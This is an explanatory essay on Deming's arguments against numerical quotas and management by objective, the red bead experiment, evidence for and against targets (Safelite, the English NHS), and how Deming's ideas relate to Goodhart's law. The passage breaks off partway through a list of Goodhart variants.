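# Deming's case against numerical quotas and its relation to Goodhart's law

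## What Deming argued against quotas and numerical goals

W. Edwards Deming (1900–1993) was an American statistician who argued late in his career that managers were doing their jobs wrongly. He learned his approach from Walter Shewhart, who worked out in the 1920s how to tell ordinary fluctuation in a factory's results from a sign of trouble. In 1950 Deming lectured on quality to Japanese industrial leaders, and many people partly credit those lectures for Japan's postwar manufacturing success. American companies began to listen around 1980, when Japanese competition was hurting them, and he taught four-day seminars to their managers through the decade.

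Deming attacked three common management practices. A numerical quota, or work standard, is a fixed amount of output that a worker must produce in a given time, such as forty parts an hour. A numerical goal is a target figure that someone, usually higher up, sets for a person or department. Management by objective, which Peter Drucker popularized in *The Practice of Management* (1954), applies the idea to managers. Each manager agrees on objectives with a superior, who later judges the manager by the results. Managers tend to pass these objectives down the organization. For example, a chief executive with a profit target asks sales for 10 percent more orders, production for 5 percent more output and purchasing for 5 percent lower costs. Each department head passes down a share of the figure, and at the lowest level these shares become workers' quotas.

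Deming's objection starts from variation. Any process gives slightly different results from day to day. Most of this variation comes from the ordinary working of the process (the materials, the machines, the training, the mix of customers), and statisticians call it common cause variation. A specific event that changes the results, such as a tool breaking, is a special cause. A process whose results vary only from common causes is a stable system, which means the range of its results is predictable, even if they are bad. Shewhart's control chart separates the two kinds of variation by plotting results over time with calculated limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the average.

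People now often read Deming's objection as an early form of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### The text and its date

Four passages in Deming's 14 points for management concern targets. They are quoted here as the Deming Institute reproduces them from his book *Out of the Crisis*. Point 10 begins "Eliminate slogans, exhortations, and targets for the work force" and gives zero defects and "new levels of productivity" as examples. Point 11a is "Eliminate work standards (quotas) on the factory floor. Substitute leadership." Point 11b, which concerns managers, is "Eliminate management by objective. Eliminate management by numbers, numerical goals. Substitute leadership." Point 12b, about the pride that managers and engineers take in their work, calls for "abolishment of the annual or merit rating and of management by objective."

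Deming's case against quotas was in print in 1982, but 1986 is the safer date for the full argument. Citations of the book differ because it had two editions under two titles, and the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points* gives the date as "1982 & 1986". MIT's Center for Advanced Engineering Study published *Quality, productivity, and competitive position* in 1982. *Out of the crisis* followed in 1986, with the old title as its subtitle. Psych Safety's *Out of the Crisis* describes this as a retitling, but the content changed too. In *The Joiner Triangle and the 14 Points*, the British statistician Henry Neave (2020) traces the points to a seminar that Deming gave for Hewlett-Packard in 1981, and finds that the 1982 versions are quite similar to the later ones but come with less discussion. Deming's second list, the "deadly diseases" of management, was still at an early stage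 in 1982, but by 1984 he was discussing all five main ones in a video.

### A goal does not move a stable system

Deming's *Out of the Crisis* devotes a chapter of some sixty pages to common causes, special causes and stable systems. The chapter implies that setting a numerical goal does not in itself change the output of a stable system. Suppose a packing team fills an average of 100 orders a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and the control chart shows a stable system with limits at 85 and 115. The manager sets a goal of 105. If the results have the usual bell-shaped spread, the team will reach 105 on about one day in six, though nobody will have done anything different on those days. The team would nearly always reach a goal of 90, as it did before the goal existed, and would practically never reach a goal of 120.

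*Deming's 14 Points* (Tamini, Gershon and Currall, 1995) gives Deming's version of point 11 as "A goal beyond the capability of the system cannot be reached." Its table compares his version with those of four interpreters, some of which are milder. Howard Gitlow's version, that work standards should take account of quality as well as quantity, would improve quotas, whereas Deming wanted to abolish them.

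An unstable system, by contrast, has no predictable output to set a goal against, so whatever figure the manager picks is a guess. Neave (2022) points out in *Workbook Days 4–6* that nobody can even assess what a process is capable of while special causes are disrupting it. The useful thing to do is find those causes and remove them.

Deming thought quotas and numerical goals put pressure on the wrong people. In a passage on the Deming Institute's pages, he estimates that 94 percent of troubles and possibilities for improvement belong to the system, which is management's responsibility, and 6 percent to special causes. These are rough estimates from experience. Joseph Juran, another quality expert, had long put the system's share at 85 percent or more. Deming made the point better in his reply to a poster that told workers their work was their self-portrait and asked whether they would sign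 it. The textbook chapter *Deming's 14 Points* reproduces his answer. He said no, "not when you give me defective canvas to work with," along with unsuitable paint and worn-out brushes.

The argument assumes that workers already put in about as much effort and ingenuity as their conditions allow. If they have slack, a goal could change the process by changing how hard people work, and the old limits would no longer hold. Deming thought little could be gained this way. His critics think the gains could be considerable, and experiments on goal-setting give them some support.

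### What people do to reach the number

A numerical goal that doesn't improve a stable system can still do damage, because somebody still has to produce the number, and some ways of producing it leave the work no better or make it worse.

A daily quota wastes the effort of both slower and faster workers. An employer who sets one rate for everybody will usually set it near what an average worker can manage. The slower half then fail however hard they try, while the faster half have no reason to exceed the quota and some reason not to, since management might raise it. According to a Quality Digest column on point 11, factory workers say that after a bad start to the day, on a poor machine or with bad material, they may as well slack off because the quota is out of reach. On a good day they reach it after six hours and then slack off too. Consultants around Deming told a similar story about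 a meter reader who stopped at a tavern at two in the afternoon rather than exceed the standard.

Deming also argued in 1989 that quotas distort production data. Once workers adjust their output to match the quota, a manager can learn little from the figures except what the quota was. Nobody can use them to find out what the process could do or how to improve it.

Deming's best-remembered example is about a telephone clerk. In the version that a reader copied into Goodreads' *Out of the Crisis Quotes*, Deming asks the clerk, Christine, whether her job is to make 25 calls an hour or to give callers "courteous satisfaction, no brushoff." "It can not be both," he concludes. Twenty-five calls an hour leaves 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. A caller whose problem takes seven minutes uses nearly three calls' worth of time, which Christine can only recover by hurrying the next few people. Her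 supervisor can count calls but has no such count of courtesy, so she will probably sacrifice courtesy to meet the quota.

Managers have more elaborate ways to meet a target. In *The New Economics*, his last book, Deming wrote that numerical goals produce "distortion and faking," especially when the system cannot deliver them. The Deming Institute quotes the rest of the sentence, which says that anybody will meet the quota allotted to him and is not responsible for the resulting losses. People often attribute the line to his earlier book, *Out of the Crisis*. That book does describe, in a passage Neave quotes, how a manager can produce a good quarter. He ships everything on hand, whatever its quality, and books it as money owed to the company. He puts off orders for material and equipment until the next quarter, and he cuts research, education and training. He can do all of this without lying,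 and the profit figure does rise.

In the mid-1980s, consultants collected cases of firms distorting their work to meet targets. One electronics firm typically shipped 30 percent of its production on the last day of the month, by rushing parts in from around the country, moving nearly finished instruments up the queue, and sometimes letting quality slip. A chemical plant could not run efficiently at the inventory level its head office required, so it kept higher stocks all year and ran them down for the two days when head office measured them, losing perhaps two days' production. Other organizations meet targets by changing how results are counted. Neave's examples are redefining a "punctual" train as one up to ten minutes late instead of five, and repeatedly changing the official definition of an unemployed person.

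Management by objective also neglects how departments depend on each other. Purchasing can meet its 5 percent saving by buying cheaper material that the production line then struggles to use. The resulting cost appears in production's figures, not purchasing's. The Management And Accounting Web's summary of *The New Economics* lists this neglect of interdependence as one of Deming's two main charges against objectives and quotas. The other is that they provide no method for achieving anything.

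Fear makes all of this worse. Deming's eighth point is to drive out fear, and he thought numerical goals were one of its most common causes. In a passage that the Deming Institute quotes, he describes management by numerical goal as an attempt to manage "without knowledge of what to do" and says it is usually management by fear. He also said that "where there is fear, there will be wrong figures." People report what they can get away with, or what they think the boss would like to see, and they keep quiet about mistakes. This can happen even when few of them are dishonest. A manager who attaches threats to a figure therefore loses some of the information it was supposed to provide.

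Most of Deming's evidence for these effects came from his own consulting experience and stories like the ones above. This evidence shows that the effects happen, but not how often they happen or whether the damage usually outweighs what a target achieves.

### Figures that nobody has

Deming also objected that a number leaves out most of what matters, even when everyone reports honestly. He took this idea from Lloyd Nelson, director of statistical methods at the Nashua Corporation. Deming wrote in *Out of the Crisis*, as quoted in Lean Blog's *Deming on "If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It"*, that "the most important figures that one needs for management are unknown or unknowable," but that managers must still take account of them.

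In his favorite example, a happy customer comes back and brings others, while an unhappy one drives others away. No ledger records this multiplying effect on later sales. Neave lists further examples from the book, including the gains from better training and supervision and from getting rid of work standards, and the losses from annual ratings and from whatever stops people taking pride in their work. "Where are the figures?" Deming asked. He warned that anyone who adopted his methods and expected to see the benefit in dollars would quantify only a trivial part of it.

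This is why Deming counted running a company on visible figures alone among the deadly diseases. He wrote that the bank account must be watched and employees and suppliers must be paid, but that a manager who looks only at visible figures will in time have "neither company nor figures." The damage is gradual. Training costs money this quarter, but its benefit never appears as a separate item in the accounts, so an honest accountant looking for savings will cut it. Managers misdirect praise for the same reason. A participant in one of Deming's seminars, quoted by the Deming Institute, observed that fighting a fire earns a good rating because the result is visible, while a person who does the job right the first time is invisible.

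In Nelson's remark, "the most important" is a judgment from experience, because nobody can rank by importance figures that nobody can obtain. Companies can also estimate some of these figures at least roughly, such as how many customers return. But Deming's conclusion requires only that some things that matter have no figure. People who are judged only on figures will neglect those things, whether or not they are the most important ones.

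### What he did not condemn

Deming supported measurement, though readers sometimes think he opposed it. He was a statistician whose main tool was a chart of numbers, and he wanted managers to use far more data on how processes behave. He objected to using a number to judge the people inside the process. Just as commonly, people misread him in the opposite way and credit him with the slogan "if you can't measure it, you can't manage it." Lean Blog documents that his sentence begins "It is wrong to suppose that" and ends by calling the idea "a costly myth."

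Deming wrote that everyone has aims, and he set himself deadlines for finishing chapters. He objected to numerical goals that one person sets for another without a road map for reaching them, which he said have "effects opposite to the effects sought." When someone announced a target, his standard question was "By what method?" He also held that a company that makes someone accountable for a goal must provide the resources to reach it.

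Some of Deming's followers soften point 11 by adding the word "arbitrary." Neave heads it "Eliminate arbitrary numerical targets," which suggests that a well-researched target would be acceptable. Tim Higgins, in *The Futility of a Numerical Goal*, looked for that distinction and could not find it. In the second edition of *The New Economics*, "arbitrary" appears once, in a remark about grading students. Higgins concludes that Deming distinguished between goals people set for themselves and goals others impose on them. Higgins seems to be right about the text. The added word matters in practice because hardly any manager believes that his own targets are arbitrary.

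Deming made one explicit exception, for numbers that are "facts of life." For example, a company may have to reduce its mistakes and defective items by 3 percent this year or go out of business. A manager who passes on such a number is reporting a constraint that already exists.

Neave (2022), in *Targets, Appraisals, Performance Indicators, Quotas, Specifications, Pay for Performance, Financial Incentives*, builds on this by sorting targets into three kinds, a classification he credits to his friend John Dowd. The kinds are facts of life; numbers for guidance and help, such as forecasts or figures that show a team what the next department needs from it; and numbers for judgment, punishment and reward. On Neave's reading, Deming condemned only the third kind. Neave's examples include a furniture store that paid its salespeople 10 percent commission on weekly sales of $7,000 or more and 5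 percent on anything less. If the rate applied to the whole week's sales, going from $6,999.99 to $7,000 raised a salesperson's commission by $350. A salesperson just short of $7,000 at the end of the week therefore had a strong incentive to pressure an undecided customer.

The sorting is useful, but as Neave himself says, the same number can be guidance under one manager and judgment under another. An employee may not learn which it was until the annual appraisal, so a prudent one will assume from the start that it is judgment. A manager who wants a figure to serve as guidance has to keep it out of pay and appraisal long enough for people to believe that it is only guidance.

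### "Substitute leadership"

Both halves of point 11 end with "Substitute leadership," which is not much help on its own. Deming was more specific in a passage in the Deming Institute's *What do you propose we replace the merit system with?*, where the aim of leadership is to go beyond finding and recording people's failures and "to remove the causes of failure."

Under Deming's approach, a supervisor plots her group's results and calculates control limits to learn whether anyone falls outside the system. Anyone who falls outside on the bad side needs individual help, and simply rearranging the work may be enough. She does not rank the people inside the limits, because the differences between them come mostly from the system. Deming used a game with red and white beads to demonstrate this to managers. She spends the rest of her time improving the system: the materials, the equipment, the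 training, and problems from the department upstream.

She still needs figures for planning. She and her staff can work out together what next year requires and how they expect to achieve it. If the result falls short, either the plan was wrong or they carried it out badly. She needs to know which, and looking for someone to blame is likely to keep her from finding out.

Deming would even have allowed posters that told everyone on the job what management was doing, month by month, to buy better materials, maintain the machines and improve the training. He thought such posters would boost morale, but said he had not yet seen one.

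## The red bead experiment and the defence of numerical targets

Deming called the red bead experiment, his best-known demonstration, "stupidly simple," yet many people who attended his four-day seminars remembered it better than any other part. He credited the original to William Boller of Hewlett-Packard, as Olsen notes in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (2007), and the Deming Institute dates his use of it from the early 1980s. The audience watched six volunteers work under a numerical standard that nothing they did could help them meet.

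### How the experiment works

The experiment uses a box of 4,000 wooden beads, 800 red and 3,200 white, and a paddle with 50 bead-sized hollows. The white beads stand for good product and the red beads for defects, which the customer will not accept. Deming played the foreman and recruited six "willing workers" from the audience, along with two inspectors, a chief inspector and someone to record the results.

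James Martin, an accounting professor, describes a day's work in the experiment. The worker mixes the beads by pouring them into a second box and back, then dips in the paddle and brings out 50. Two inspectors count the red beads separately, the chief inspector checks their counts, and the worker returns the beads to the box. The standard is 50 white beads a day. Each of the six workers does this for four days, so a full run produces 24 counts.

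The foreman's behavior matters as much as the beads. In *The Experiment on Red Beads* (2021), Neave describes a foreman who trains the workers in absurd detail, down to holding the paddle at 44 degrees, and forbids questions and comments. The foreman praises workers who draw few red beads for their care and concentration, and criticizes the technique of those who draw many. After the fourth day, Deming dismissed the three workers with the most red beads and kept the other three to work double shifts. In Neave's version, the customer cancels the contract anyway and the company closes. Deming used to say that having two inspectors count independently was about the only thing management got right.

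Everybody in the room can see that the box contains red beads, but they still react to the counts. Neave had read about the experiment in 1982 and expected to be bored when he saw Deming run it in London three years later. He looked up from his book and saw the delegates applauding low counts and gasping at high ones.

### One run, worked through

Martin reproduces the red beads that each worker drew at a seminar in West Springfield, Massachusetts, on February 6, 1985.

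| Worker | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 14 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 43 |
| Pat | 17 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 35 |
| Bob | 11 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 31 |
| Steve | 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 31 |
| Horst | 12 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 43 |
| Dave | 9 | 11 | 7 | 10 | 37 |
| All | 71 | 51 | 50 | 48 | 220 |

A manager could easily read too much into these figures. He might conclude that the workers were learning because defects fell every day, or that a word from the foreman had helped Pat, who drew 17 on the first day and then only 5. He might also see a solid case for dismissing Dick and Horst, who were the two worst workers over the first two days and again over the last two. If luck alone decides, the same two people will come bottom in both halves about one time in fifteen. Under Deming's rule, Dave would have lost his job too, and Pat would have kept his, because of a difference of two beads.

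The control chart gives no support to any of these stories. The 24 draws contain 220 red beads, a mean of 9.17. If every hollow in the paddle has the same chance of catching a red bead, the standard deviation of a single count is √(9.17 × (1 − 9.17/50)), or about 2.74. The control limits are three standard deviations either side of the mean:

9.17 ± 3√(9.17 × (1 − 9.17/50)) = 9.17 ± 8.21, or about 1.0 to 17.4.

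Every count, from 5 to 17, falls within the limits. The first day's total of 71 is fairly high, but also within the limits for a day's total.

The same arithmetic gives the expected gap between the best and worst of six identical workers. A total of four draws has a standard deviation of about 5.5 beads, and the gap between the highest and lowest of six such totals averages about 2.5 standard deviations, or roughly 14 beads. The actual gap was 12, slightly smaller than the average expected from chance alone.

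Workers had almost no chance of meeting the standard of 50 white beads. With one bead in five red, the chance of drawing no red beads is 0.8 to the fiftieth power, about 1 in 70,000. At 24 draws a seminar, a foreman would see it about once in 2,900 seminars. Neave's foreman relents after the first round and asks for no more than five red beads. A worker will draw that few about one time in twenty, and the foreman will then praise the result as good workmanship.

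Threats can also seem to work. When Neave ran the experiment at a company in Ireland, he announced before the third round that an appraisal would decide who stayed. Red beads fell from 65 in the second round to 48 in the third. The best performer, with only 3 red beads, was the plant manager. All 24 counts in that run were inside the control limits too.

People who know some statistics usually expect a long-run average of 10 red beads per draw, since a fifth of the beads are red. Deming told a member of his audience "not to assume what you don't know." Dipping a paddle into a box is mechanical sampling, which need not behave like drawing random numbers, because the red and white beads may differ slightly in size or weight, and the paddle's hollows may differ too. Edwards (1998), in *Deming's red bead experiment and mechanical sampling*, worked out control limits that allow for this. Deming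 used four paddles over the years, and their long-run averages were 11.3, 9.6, 9.2 and 9.4. Only management could have replaced the worst paddle with the best, which would have cut defects by nearly a fifth.

### What the beads leave out

The main objection is that the experiment's design guarantees Deming's conclusion. The bead workers cannot affect their results, so a quota does not help them. Olsen takes one lesson of the experiment to be that pleading with workers or setting quotas only demoralizes them. That is true of the bead workers, but most workers have at least some influence over their results, and the experiment cannot show whether a target would help them.

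The experiment does support a narrower claim, that people readily see skill, effort and improvement in figures that reflect none, even when they can see how the figures were produced. A manager who ranks real employees may be making the same mistake, and a control chart is a reasonable way to check. The chart can also reveal real differences. In Olsen's classroom version, students count the red M&M's in small bags, but three students unknowingly get larger bags. Every time, the count from at least one larger bag has been above the chart's upper limit.

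The red bead experiment also reveals little about distortion, because nobody can fake a count when the inspectors are honest. One trainer described an exception in a comment to Quality Digest. Nobody had tried to cheat in the trainer's first 30 or 40 groups, but then workers in one class pocketed red beads and inspectors reported low numbers. The trainers then varied the foreman's honesty over another 50 to 60 classes. Workers and inspectors cheated in every class where they knew that management was cheating, and in no others. This is an anecdote from a training room, but it suggests that an impossible standard may not be enough to make people falsify figures, and that they may also need to think the people in charge are dishonest.

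### The case for specific, hard goals

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed the main theory in defence of numerical targets. They found that people with a specific, difficult goal outperform people with an easy goal or people simply told to do their best. They argue that a goal directs attention to the task, makes people work harder and persist longer, and leads them to look for better methods.

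Deming asked "By what method?", implying that a goal is useless until somebody supplies the method. Locke and Latham think that a hard goal often makes a person find one, which directly answers his objection. For example, a driver who has to deliver 20 percent more parcels may start by planning a better route.

In Locke and Latham's goal-setting theory, a goal works only if the person has the ability and resources to reach it, is committed to it, and gets feedback on progress. On a complex task that people have not yet learned, a hard target for results can make performance worse, so Locke and Latham recommend a learning goal instead, such as finding several ways to do the job. The bead workers lack the ability to meet their quota, so goal-setting theory also predicts that a quota will not improve their performance.

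Even Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), prominent critics of goals, acknowledged in *Goals gone wild* that hundreds of studies in many countries show that specific, challenging goals can improve performance. They objected to the side effects, most of which Deming would have recognized. In their account, goals encourage risk-taking and unethical behavior, and narrow people's focus so that they neglect whatever has no goal. Goals can also inhibit learning, damage an organization's culture and reduce people's interest in the work for its own sake.

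Locke and Latham replied in the same journal that the critics had relied on anecdotes and poor scholarship, and the critics answered with a piece whose title included "scholars gone wild." Much of the dispute was about how common the side effects are, which a collection of cases of goals going wrong cannot establish. Lisa Ordóñez later compared goals to a powerful drug in Eller College of Management's *How should we be using goals* (2018). She also described getting through a mile-long swim by setting herself goals for the remaining laps, a practice Deming would not have objected to.

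### Management by objective

*Goal Setting and Task Performance*, a review of studies from 1969 to 1980, traces researchers' interest in goals partly to academic psychology and partly to management by objective. Robert Rodgers and John Hunter reviewed 70 studies of management by objective in 1991, and 68 of them showed gains in productivity. OpenStax's *Management by Objectives*, a textbook chapter, reports that the average gain was more than 40 percent. Gains were largest where top managers believed in the system and used it themselves.

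An earlier review gives reason to distrust that average. *Studies in MBO Effectiveness* (Kondrasuk, 1981) reviewed 185 studies and found that the better the research design, the weaker the support for management by objectives. The five well-controlled experiments leaned toward finding it ineffective. The red bead experiment would lead one to expect roughly this pattern, because companies often adopt a new management system after a bad year, and the next year tends to be better whatever anyone does. A simple before-and-after comparison credits the system with the whole improvement.

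Kondrasuk concluded that whether management by objective works depends on circumstances. According to OpenStax, it tends to do better in private firms, away from direct contact with customers, and over periods of less than two years. The better short-term results fit Deming's complaint that managers can meet a target by cutting things whose value shows up later, but another explanation may be that enthusiasm for a new system wears off.

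### Piece rates at Safelite

The best evidence against Deming comes from Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car windows in the United States, which moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates during 1994 and 1995. Under the new system, it paid them about $20 for each window, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) used monthly records for 3,707 installers over 19 months. Because Safelite phased in the change, he could follow the same people under both systems and adjust for the month and the year.

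The average installer fitted 2.69 windows a day on hourly wages and 3.23 on piece rates. After adjusting for month and year, Lazear put the total gain at 36 percent. When he compared each worker only with himself, the gain was 20 percent, which he took to be the pure effect of the incentive. Much of the rest came from changes in the workforce, because piece rates helped Safelite keep and attract fast installers. Lazear's published version of 2000 gives the total as 44 percent. Most of the difference is probably arithmetic, since his 1996 figure was a change of 0.36 in the logarithm of output, which corresponds to an increase of 43 percent.

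Output also rose further the longer workers had been on piece rates, whereas a gain due to the novelty of the change should have faded. Their pay went up by nearly 10 percent, and the company's profits rose too.

Safelite also had an unusually good check on quality. A badly fitted windshield tends to break soon, and the company knew who had fitted each one. Before taking on any more paid work, the installer had to replace the broken windshield in his own time and pay for the glass. Lazear thought this made the case for piece rates especially strong at Safelite, and he warned that they might not suit managerial and professional jobs as well.

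A piece rate differs from a quota because it sets no figure at which a fast worker may as well stop. Safelite therefore avoided one of Deming's main objections to quotas. But its results count against his view that workers have little slack. The same people in the same job fitted about a fifth more windows once they were paid for each one. One of his followers might reply that the pay scheme is part of the system, and that management had changed it. That is fair, but a quota with a bonus attached also changes the system, and nobody can rule out in advance that it will raise output.

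### Waiting times in the English health service

The English National Health Service tried targets on a much larger scale. From 2001 the government gave each health care organization a published rating of up to three stars, based mainly on a few key targets. Managers of badly rated organizations risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the system "targets and terror." Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services without these penalties, which made them a natural comparison.

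Reported waiting times in England fell sharply. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. By the spring of 2004 the figure was 5.3 percent, even though more people were coming in. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for planned hospital admission. In Scotland, 10 percent of patients on the waiting list had waited that long, as had 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

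The ambulance figures help separate the effect of a target from the effect of the penalties attached to it. From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but three years later some were reaching only 40 percent. Once the target counted toward the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent within a year. Deming would have predicted that the target alone would do little. He would also have predicted the apparent manipulation of the data. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and some records showed a suspicious spike at eight minutes.

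Some hospitals drafted in extra staff and canceled operations during the period when officials measured emergency waits. Some kept patients outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a target for getting patients off trolleys and into beds by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In the worst case that Bevan and Hood report, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

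It is hard to say how much of the improvement was real, because nobody audited the figures systematically. Official figures for 2004/05 showed that 96 percent of emergency patients got through within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said that they had. The survey figure had been 69 percent two years earlier, so patients did notice an improvement, though a smaller one than the official figures showed. For planned admissions, auditors who checked 41 hospital organizations in 2002 found deliberate misreporting at three. Cheating on that scale could hardly account for the whole gap between England and Wales. Bevan and Hood left open how much of the improvement was real. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes, later wrote that there was "no doubt" that the approach had worked on waiting times. He is probably right, but waiting-time figures do not record harm such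 as that to a patient who lost his sight while waiting for a follow-up appointment.

### Control over the result, and what the number captures

Deming and the defenders of targets disagree most about how much of the result the worker controls, but also about how much of the work's value the number measures. The bead count measured everything the customer wanted, but the workers had no control over it. Safelite's installers had a lot of control, and the window count and the rule about breakages covered most of what mattered. English hospital managers could do a good deal about waiting times, but the figures left out most of the quality of care.

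Deming's estimate that 94 percent of troubles belong to the system does not settle how much workers control. Suppose that every installer on an hourly wage settles at about the same comfortable pace. The differences in their output come mostly from traffic, weather and the kinds of cars that come in, and a control chart shows a stable system without revealing the slack that all the installers share. The estimate could be exactly right about those differences even if the whole group could work a fifth faster if they earned more by doing so.

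Deming's case is therefore weakest for routine work with a countable product and traceable defects, where he might have expected it to be strongest. It is stronger for managers, because they usually have more ways of reaching a number, including ways that do harm elsewhere, and the number usually measures less of their job.

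## How Deming's argument compares with Goodhart's law

Deming first published his attack on quotas in 1982, seven years after the economist Charles Goodhart published the remark behind Goodhart's law and fifteen years before the law took its familiar wording. He can therefore be called a forerunner only of the popular maxim, and he was one of many.

### Who warned of what, and when

Goodhart worked at the Bank of England, and his remark was about monetary policy. In a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1975, he wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." As Davies explains in *goodhart as epistemologist*, he was thinking of the link between Britain's money supply and the prices and economic activity that policymakers ultimately cared about. Because the link had been fairly stable, they set targets for the money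 supply in the hope of steering prices and activity, and the link broke down. This could happen without anyone cheating, as long as banks and their customers behaved differently once the policy changed.

FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* traces the general maxim "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" to a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities. She was building on Keith Hoskin, who had put it in similar words a year earlier. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which reveals less about any particular student the more everybody expects to get one.

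The American social scientist Donald Campbell probably has a better claim than Goodhart to the general idea. He wrote in 1976 that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort whatever it is supposed to monitor (quoted in Education Week, 2018). Jeff Rodamar argued in *There ought to be a law!* (2018) that Campbell deserves priority because versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, agrees that Campbell seems to have been first and thinks the two men found the problem independently. But Campbell worried about people exploiting a metric, whereas Goodhart had noticed that conclusions drawn from past data can fail when the rules change.

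Management writers had been giving similar warnings for decades. In 1938 Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon published a book on measuring city services such as police and libraries. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Holding Accountability to Account*, they found numerical measures of performance mostly inappropriate, partly because nobody could tell whether a city did better because its staff were more competent or because its conditions were easier. Deming made much the same point with his bead experiment more than forty years later.

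V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements" is even closer to Deming on quotas. In one of its examples, which the Management And Accounting Web summarizes, investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month. Toward the end of each month they picked quick, easy cases and left more urgent ones waiting. Factory managers with a production quota did the same with orders, and managers chasing monthly production records neglected repairs. Ridgway also doubted that adding more measures would solve the problem, since people then have to guess how much of one is worth giving up for another. Psych Safety's entry on the article lists earlier related work by Robert Merton (1940), Chris Argyris (1952) and Joseph Berliner (earlier in 1956). In 1975, the year of Goodhart's paper, Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While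 Hoping for B." One of his examples was universities that hope for good teaching but reward research.

Nobody seems to have found a criticism of quotas by Deming from before 1975. He may well have criticized them to clients and students for years, but the earliest dated evidence is his 1981 seminar for Hewlett-Packard. The best argument for an earlier date concerns his theory. A paper by Michael Tveite, reprinted in Backaitis and Rosen's *Readings on Managing Organizational Quality* (1990), derives all 14 points from a distinction in Deming's 1950 textbook on sampling. A statistician can study a batch of goods to decide what to do with that batch, or to learn how to improve the process that made it. Tveite thinks Deming was telling managers to switch from the first to the second. That would make the root of the argument 25 years older than Goodhart's paper, but a distinction between two kinds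 of statistical study is very different from a warning about quotas.

There is no sign that either man drew on the other. Goodhart wrote before Deming published his books on management. In a 1989 paper that restates his objections to quotas, Deming credits Lloyd Nelson and recommends Alfie Kohn's book against competition, but does not mention Goodhart.

### Joiner's three responses

Later writers connected Deming's and Goodhart's ideas mainly through a list by Brian Joiner, a statistician and consultant who worked with Deming. Joiner held that people under pressure to meet a target can improve the system, distort the system, or distort the data. Deming often cited the list, according to Lean Blog (2025). Lean Blog's *When It's Easier to Distort the System Than it is to Improve* (2021) first credited the list to the consultant Peter Scholtes, then corrected this to Joiner. Scholtes was a colleague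 who had worked with Joiner on a 1985 paper about management by results.

That 1985 paper, which Backaitis and Rosen also reprint, contains the ideas behind the list but not the list itself. Joiner describes managers who negotiate goals they have already secretly met. He expects people to juggle the figures more as the pressure to reach an impossible goal grows. He also tells a story about Soviet nail factories that made too many large nails when officials judged them by weight and too few when officials counted the nails. Donald Wheeler's *Understanding Variation* (1993) quotes the list and says Joiner came up with it several years earlier, so it probably dates from the second half of the 1980s.

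Cedric Chin, a business writer, illustrates the list in Commoncog's *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think* with a factory that has a target of 10,000 units a month. After a good month, the manager can hold back the surplus and count it toward the next month's target, which distorts the system. After a bad month, he can unpack finished goods from the warehouse and send them past the automatic counter again, which distorts the data. Data can also be distorted less blatantly. Hunter's *Distorting the System, Distorting the Data or Improving the System* gives the example of a software team that wants to show it is fixing bugs faster. The team can start the clock only when a user has filled in the right form, and stop it when the developer says the bug is fixed. If the bug is still there, the user has to file a new report and the clock restarts from zero.

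In a Commoncog essay, Chin mainly argues that Joiner's list is more useful to managers than Goodhart's law. The law only describes a problem, but each item on the list implies something managers can do about it. A company can make its system hard to distort, make its data hard to distort, and give people enough slack to improve the system. Chin emphasizes the last of these most, because people who don't know what causes a number to rise can't raise it honestly.

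His main example is Amazon, where leaders meet every week to review 400 to 500 metrics. They separate the results they want, such as sales, from the things staff can control directly. When the company was expanding beyond books, it wanted a wider selection and asked its retail teams to create more product pages. They did so enthusiastically, partly by signing up distributors with long catalogs. Commoncog's *Amazon’s Category Expansion* quotes Colin Bryar, a former Amazon executive, as saying that warehouses ended up full of goods that weren't selling. The cost of holding stock rose without an increase in sales.

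Amazon then revised the metric to count views of product pages, so that a page nobody looked at earned no credit. Next it used the percentage of views for which the product was in stock, and finally the percentage for which the product was in stock and ready for two-day shipping. Amazon weighted by views rather than sales because running out of a popular product would reduce its sales, and a sales-weighted metric would then have given the shortage less weight. Bryar says that it took a little over a year to get this right, and that sales rose when teams improved the final metric. The finance department, which had no stake in whether the numbers looked good, certified the data.

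The rise in sales is weak evidence for the final metric, since Amazon was growing quickly anyway (its sales in the last quarter of 2000 were 44 percent higher than a year before). The early failure is more convincing, because the teams produced what Amazon had asked for and it didn't help. Deming would presumably have liked the patient search for what drives sales. But Amazon still gave its teams numbers to hit, and Chin does not think a company can do without numerical goals. He uses tools from Deming's school to make targets work, whereas Deming wanted to get rid of them.

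### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Amazon's teams did not cheat. "They did what we asked them to do," Bryar says. Goodhart's law, as people now use it, covers both honest failures like this one and outright gaming. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy can break its connection with the goal:

- Regressional: choosing whatever scores highest on a proxy also means choosing for luck and measurement error.
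- Extremal: pushing the proxy to unusual values leads into conditions where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: somebody acts on the proxy in a way that does not carry through to the goal, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything.
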